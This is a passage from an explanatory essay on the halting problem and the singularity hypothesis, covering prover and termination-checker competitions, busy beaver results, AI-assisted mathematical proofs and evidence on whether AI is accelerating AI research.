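The organisers also enter a 2009 version of Prover9 as a fixed baseline for measuring progress. It solved 119 of the 500 theorems. Turing's theorem applies to both provers, so the gap between 119 and 455 comes from better search methods.

TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire won every division again on 27 July 2026. Vampire had a limit of 180 seconds on an ordinary server processor in that competition, according to a run log from TPTP (2026).

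These percentages depend on how the organisers choose the problems. Sutcliffe (2026) explains in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* that each problem in the library has a difficulty rating, from 0.00 for easy to 1.00 for unsolved, based on how existing provers have done on it. The competition draws at random from the problems rated between 0.21 and 0.99, leaving out the easy ones because nearly every prover would solve them and the unsolved ones because probably none would. A score of 91 per cent is therefore a share of problems that some prover could already solve, not of all formulas or even of all those in the library.

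The organisers reorder the formulas, remove comments and favour problems new to the library to counter provers tuned to familiar problems. Vampire 5.0 solved 33 of the 43 new first-order theorems in 2025, or 77 per cent, noticeably lower than its overall score.

### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started in 2024, avoided this kind of selection by covering every pair of the 4,694 equations that use a single operation at most four times, not counting trivial variants. For each pair, the question was whether the first equation implies the second, which makes about 22 million questions. No algorithm can answer every such question if the equations may be of any length.

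One of the questions is whether x·y = y·x implies x·(y·z) = (x·y)·z. It doesn't, and the game of rock, paper, scissors is a counterexample. Let x·y be the winner when x plays y. The order of the players makes no difference, so the first equation holds. But rock·(paper·scissors) is rock·scissors, which is rock, whereas (rock·paper)·scissors is paper·scissors, which is scissors.

*Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes running Vampire on all of these problems. Vampire alternated between searching for a refutation and searching for a finite counterexample like this one, and the time limit rose from round to round. It solved most problems within the shortest limit. It proved all the true implications and refuted most of the false ones.

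This is better evidence that hard cases are rare than a competition score is, because nobody removed the difficult questions. But the equations are all very short, and the result doesn't show how a prover would do on longer ones. The remaining cases were all false implications, as one would expect, since some false implications have only infinite counterexamples.

### How a termination checker works

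A termination checker tries to determine whether a program always halts. A common method is to look for a ranking function, a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through a loop but cannot keep falling forever. Consider this loop, where x and y are whole numbers:

while x < y: add 3 to x and add 1 to y.

Both numbers grow, so it may not be obvious that the loop ends. But the gap y − x shrinks by 2 each time. Starting from x = 0 and y = 7, the values are:

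| Passes completed | x | y | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | −1 |

The loop continues only while y − x is positive. This whole number falls by 2 on each pass, so it can't stay positive forever. So the loop halts from every starting point, not just the one in the table.

A checker can find this function automatically by trying expressions of the form ax + by, where a and b are unknown numbers. Each pass changes the expression by 3a + b, which must be negative. The expression must also stay above some fixed number as long as x < y. The choice a = −1, b = 1 meets both conditions, and standard software for solving inequalities finds it at once.

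Now suppose the loop also adds 3 to y. The gap then never changes, so if x starts less than y, it stays less than y. To prove that a program can run forever, a checker looks for a condition, such as x < y, that the program can reach, that each pass preserves, and that keeps the loop going.

Neither method always works. Some loops halt but have no simple ranking function, and others run forever but have no simple condition that proves it. A checker can try more complicated expressions, but it must stop searching at some point.

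### The termination category of SV-COMP

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests such checkers on programs written in C. The 2026 termination category contained 2,146 tasks. According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, each checker had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The scoring strongly discourages guesses:

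| Checker's answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program always halts | 2 | −32 |
| The program can run forever | 1 | −16 |

A checker scores zero for answering "unknown", so a definite answer raises its expected score only if that answer has more than about a 94 per cent chance of being right.

SV-COMP (2026) lists PROTON as the winner with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, or 90 per cent. UAutomizer came second with 2,616 and AProVE third with 2,077. These scores give extra weight to the smaller groups of tasks, so they do not measure the share of programs solved. Without the weighting, PROTON earned 3,032 of 3,492 points. If it made no mistakes, it failed to score on between 230 and 460 programs, or 11 to 21 per cent of the total.

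The best checker also depends on the kind of program. In a separate category of 215 termination tasks based on Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 of 257 points, but PROTON scored only 37. A simple program that ran both could do better than either without getting past any theoretical limit.

The failures may also occur because a decidable problem takes too long to solve. A loop whose only memory is two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible states. If it takes no further input, a checker could in principle run it until it either halted or repeated a state, which would prove that it never halts. Whether the loop halts is therefore decidable, but at a billion steps per second the check could take almost 600 years.

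SV-COMP's tasks are even more selective than CASC's in one respect, because every task comes with an expected answer, which excludes programs whose behaviour nobody has worked out. The tasks are also public, and during a training phase the teams see their checkers' results and fix bugs. The scores are good evidence that checkers can handle many programs of the kinds in the collection, but they don't measure how many other programs would be too hard for everyone.

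### Language models on the same task

A language model can predict whether a program halts without finding a ranking function or any other justification. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested whether leading models could predict if each program in the termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025 halts for all inputs. The evaluation also required proofs to meet conditions checked by machine.

The proofs matter because a high share of right answers can be misleading. In the 2026 collection, 1,346 of the 2,146 programs always halt, so a model that answered "halts" every time would be right in 63 per cent of cases. Under the competition's rules, before weighting, it would gain 2,692 points for its right answers and lose 25,600 for the wrong ones.

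When a checker reports that a program can run forever, SV-COMP requires a witness, a description of the endless run that other software can confirm. The witness is a kind of diagram whose nodes are program states and whose arrows are steps between them. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* favours simpler evidence, a "divergence precondition", which is a condition under which the program never halts. For the loop that adds 3 to both numbers, x < y is such a condition. A model could find it by any means, including a guess, and a checker could then confirm it without relying on the model.

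SV-COMP is more lenient when the answer is "halts". Beyer and Strejček explain that few tools can yet check proofs of termination, so in 2026 these proofs did not affect the score. A language model could therefore earn two points for a correct answer it could not justify. This matters little when ranking established checkers, which are built to answer only when they have a proof, but it would matter for an AI system that had to decide whether its new code was safe to run.

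Pairing a language model with a checker can filter out wrong answers, but by Turing's theorem the pair will still leave some programs undecided.

### The five-state busy beaver

The busy beaver problem, which Bringsjord used in one of his arguments, covers every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, so machines can be selected only by size. His version concerns the number of 1s that a halting machine leaves on the tape. Another, equally hard version is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

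The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove this was the record, someone had to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts.

A five-state table has ten entries, and each can take 21 forms, which makes almost 17 trillion tables. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, finished the proof in 2024. In outline, it works like this:

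1. Start with an empty table and run the machine, filling in an entry only when the machine needs it. Many tables differ only in entries that the machine never uses, or in the names of their states, so this leaves 181,385,789 machines to consider.
2. Run each machine for a limited time to find those that halt quickly.
3. Apply general tests for machines that never halt. One test looks for a machine that keeps repeating the same pattern of moves, perhaps further along the tape each time. Another looks for a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never halts.
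4. Write individual proofs for the dozen or so machines that pass through all the general tests undecided.

One of the last machines, Skelet #1, eventually settles into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 10⁵⁰ steps. No computer could run that many steps one at a time, so the researchers had to find rules that describe enormous numbers of steps at once.

A contributor known only as mxdys wrote the complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof confirmed that S(5) is 47,176,870, so the halting problem on a blank tape is solved for five-state, two-symbol machines. A few general methods were enough for almost all the machines, and the rest required new ideas.

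### Six states and the limits of set theory

The six-state problem is much harder. In June 2025 mxdys showed that S(6) is greater than 2↑↑↑5. Written with ordinary exponents, 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on). The number of 2s in that tower is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

By then, researchers had reduced the undecided six-state machines to a few thousand, out of about 60 quadrillion possible tables. One undecided machine, called Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if odd numbers ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one.

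If odd and even numbers appear about equally often, as they seem to, Antihydra becomes less and less likely to halt as the sequence goes on. It therefore almost certainly runs forever, but in 2025 nobody could prove it. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a question about a similar sequence that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades. Hard cases thus appear even among very small machines, though only a tiny share of those machines are hard.

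At some larger size, the usual axioms of mathematics, the axioms of set theory known as ZFC, are no longer enough. One can build a Turing machine that goes through all the consequences of ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would also prove ZFC's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

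If such a machine has n states, ZFC can't determine the value of S(n) either. If ZFC could prove that S(n) is some number k, it could also prove what the machine does in its first k steps, and therefore that the machine never halts if it is still running after k steps.

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a 7,910-state machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, assuming certain stronger axioms are consistent. Stefan O'Rear later removed the need for that assumption and cut the number of states to 748, and Johannes Riebel reached 745 in 2023. Others have since found smaller examples. Any such machine must have at least six states, because the proof for five states covers every machine of that size. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC already cannot determine the Busy Beaver value for 20 states.

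Like Lucas's argument, this doesn't show that people can do something computers can't, because both can conclude that the 745-state machine never halts if they assume that ZFC is consistent.

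## What AI systems have done in mathematics and AI research

Bringsjord supported his case against the singularity partly with claims about what machines could not do in 2009 and 2012. Later machines can do most of those things. An intelligence explosion would also require AI systems to speed up the research that produces their successors, and there is new evidence about whether they do.

### The claims of 2009 and 2012

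Bringsjord argued in 2009 that people hypercompute. His empirical evidence was that, as Descartes had predicted, no machine had yet matched people in conversation or general competence. Descartes thought a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action.

This was a fair description of AI in 2009, when a chess program could play chess and do nothing else. A current language model can discuss a poem, explain a tax form and write software with the same network. Bringsjord's paper itself places standard neural networks among the systems that can compute only what a Turing machine can. So neither conversation nor switching between unrelated tasks requires hypercomputation.

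Today's models still fail in some situations that a sensible person would handle well. Such failures have never been strong evidence for hypercomputation, because engineers may not have found the right program yet. Bringsjord also doesn't need this evidence. He accepted as early as 1992 that a machine would one day pass Turing's test, and his mathematical arguments, such as the one from the busy beaver problem, don't depend on what machines can do at any given time.

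In 2012 he and his co-authors gave a different example, writing that no machine could take a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation, such as f(n) = 1² + 2² + … + n², and write a program that computes it. Vinge replied at the time that this sounded feasible with existing software. Language models now do it routinely and can work from much vaguer requests. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic reports that its language model Claude can work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem, so people need to supply only the goal.

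### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which its value is 0) are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years.

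Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

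Nobody could check a proof of this length by reading it, but computers could. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
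3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers also have a formal guarantee, based on set theory, of never accepting an invalid proof.

In Lean, a theorem's statement acts as a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. Producing Alpöge's proof was therefore an extreme case of writing a program to meet a specification, a task that Bringsjord and his co-authors considered beyond machines in 2012.

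It also bears on Ewert's objection that anyone who can evaluate an addition to an intelligence must already be that intelligent. The proof checkers could not have discovered the proof, and the people who ran them could confirm that it was correct without understanding it.

But the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Torres, summarising a report in Quanta Magazine, contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. An internal OpenAI model had also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, to be solved. The single-prompt results are better evidence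 of what a model can do with little help, though people still contributed by choosing the questions.

### Why the proof does not conflict with Turing's theorem

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain simple program never halts. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly if every positive whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ),

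where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. A program could test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt if it ever found a number that broke the rule. Alpöge's proof establishes that this program runs forever. Turing's theorem rules out a method that answers such questions for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from answering one of them.

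Turing's result doesn't prevent a machine from finding the proof either. A machine can always complete the half of the decision problem that involves finding a proof when one exists, in this case by trying every possible piece of Lean code in order of length.

An exhaustive search would have taken too long to find this proof, though shorter ones may exist. Even if there were only ten possibilities for each line, a proof of 17 million lines would be one of 10^17,000,000 candidates, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Alpöge and Claude found the proof by searching far better, which is also how the leading theorem provers beat older ones in competitions.

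A machine cannot do the other half, which is to recognise in every case that no proof exists. An earlier failure illustrates the problem. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) described how a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, but it improved a known lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Nobody knew then whether Claude had missed an existing proof or whether the usual axioms were too weak to provide one. Mathematicians learned the answer three months later only because a proof was found.

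### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

A machine can solve hard mathematical problems without being able to design a better machine. The most detailed evidence on machines' ability to design better ones comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

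In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. METR found that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the faster progress. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

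The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusions.

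Even if the estimate is right, it describes people working with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The estimate is therefore better evidence for Chalmers's second premise, in which people improve the methods they used to create AI, than for his third, in which machines design their successors.

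The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread started in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from a training method that OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to help from AI, because coding agents were not good enough then. The research group Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, and linked it to reasoning models.

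The cause of the speed-up matters because a new training method might raise the pace only once, whereas help from AI could increase with every new model. METR agrees that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but thinks that AI has since become the main cause. The report's reasons for this view are redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the speed-up could lead to further speed-ups.

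### Research tasks without a clear answer

METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. In an earlier attempt of this kind, the models failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

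A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can evidently miss differences that matter in real work, so a doubled rate of progress on the index need not mean that research ability is improving twice as fast.

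Anthropic similarly says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

These results are good evidence that current models cannot replace a whole research team. They are much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, since that depends on how quickly the remaining weaknesses disappear. Epoch AI's tasks may also differ from those that limit progress at Anthropic, because Epoch AI studies AI systems but does not train leading models.

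### Thorstad's argument about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a sceptical case that can be tested against this kind of evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that its intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude above ours. His argument does not depend on Turing's theorem or on any problem being undecidable.

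Thorstad warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Because sustained explosive growth is so unusual, he thinks anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence.

He expects progress in AI to slow down partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Machines doing the research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems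 themselves.

Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. An AI system that designed a better chip in a second would still have to wait for someone to build the factory and supply the electricity. Physical limits also apply, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

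Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess and Go programs. This point is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in those odds. Since intelligence has no agreed unit, the same data can look like steady or explosive growth. METR's statement that progress has doubled also depends on the scale of its index.

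Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is stronger. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportional through many generations. The example also concerns a difference in design ability, which is not the same as intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but could not have designed a computer.

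### Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, which counts against the view that one must already be in effect. But a single year at one company is also a local observation, like the example of Turing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments did not prevent that doubling, though it could still prevent later ones.

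Cotra's calculation indicates that the doubling may have required AI methods to improve three times as fast as before. She treats the capability of AI as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to rise from two units a year to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three.

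Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. To triple that rate without extra computing power, researchers would have to do 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start of the speed-up and perhaps ten times now, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

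Both sides can use this result. AI may already be multiplying researchers' work by ten, and Cotra expects the effect to grow as models improve. If it compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, ten times the work only doubles the rate of progress. Thorstad's point about ideas also applies here, because faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace.

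A simplified calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that every doubling of AI's capability makes research go twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The time for later doublings depends on how much harder each one is than the last:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the previous one | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
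| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the first row, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months, so growth would be explosive until something else stopped it. In the second row, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and in the third it slows down, even though AI doubles the speed of research every time. To find out which row is closest to reality, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. METR's public figures cover only about one year of faster progress, which is too short to determine either.
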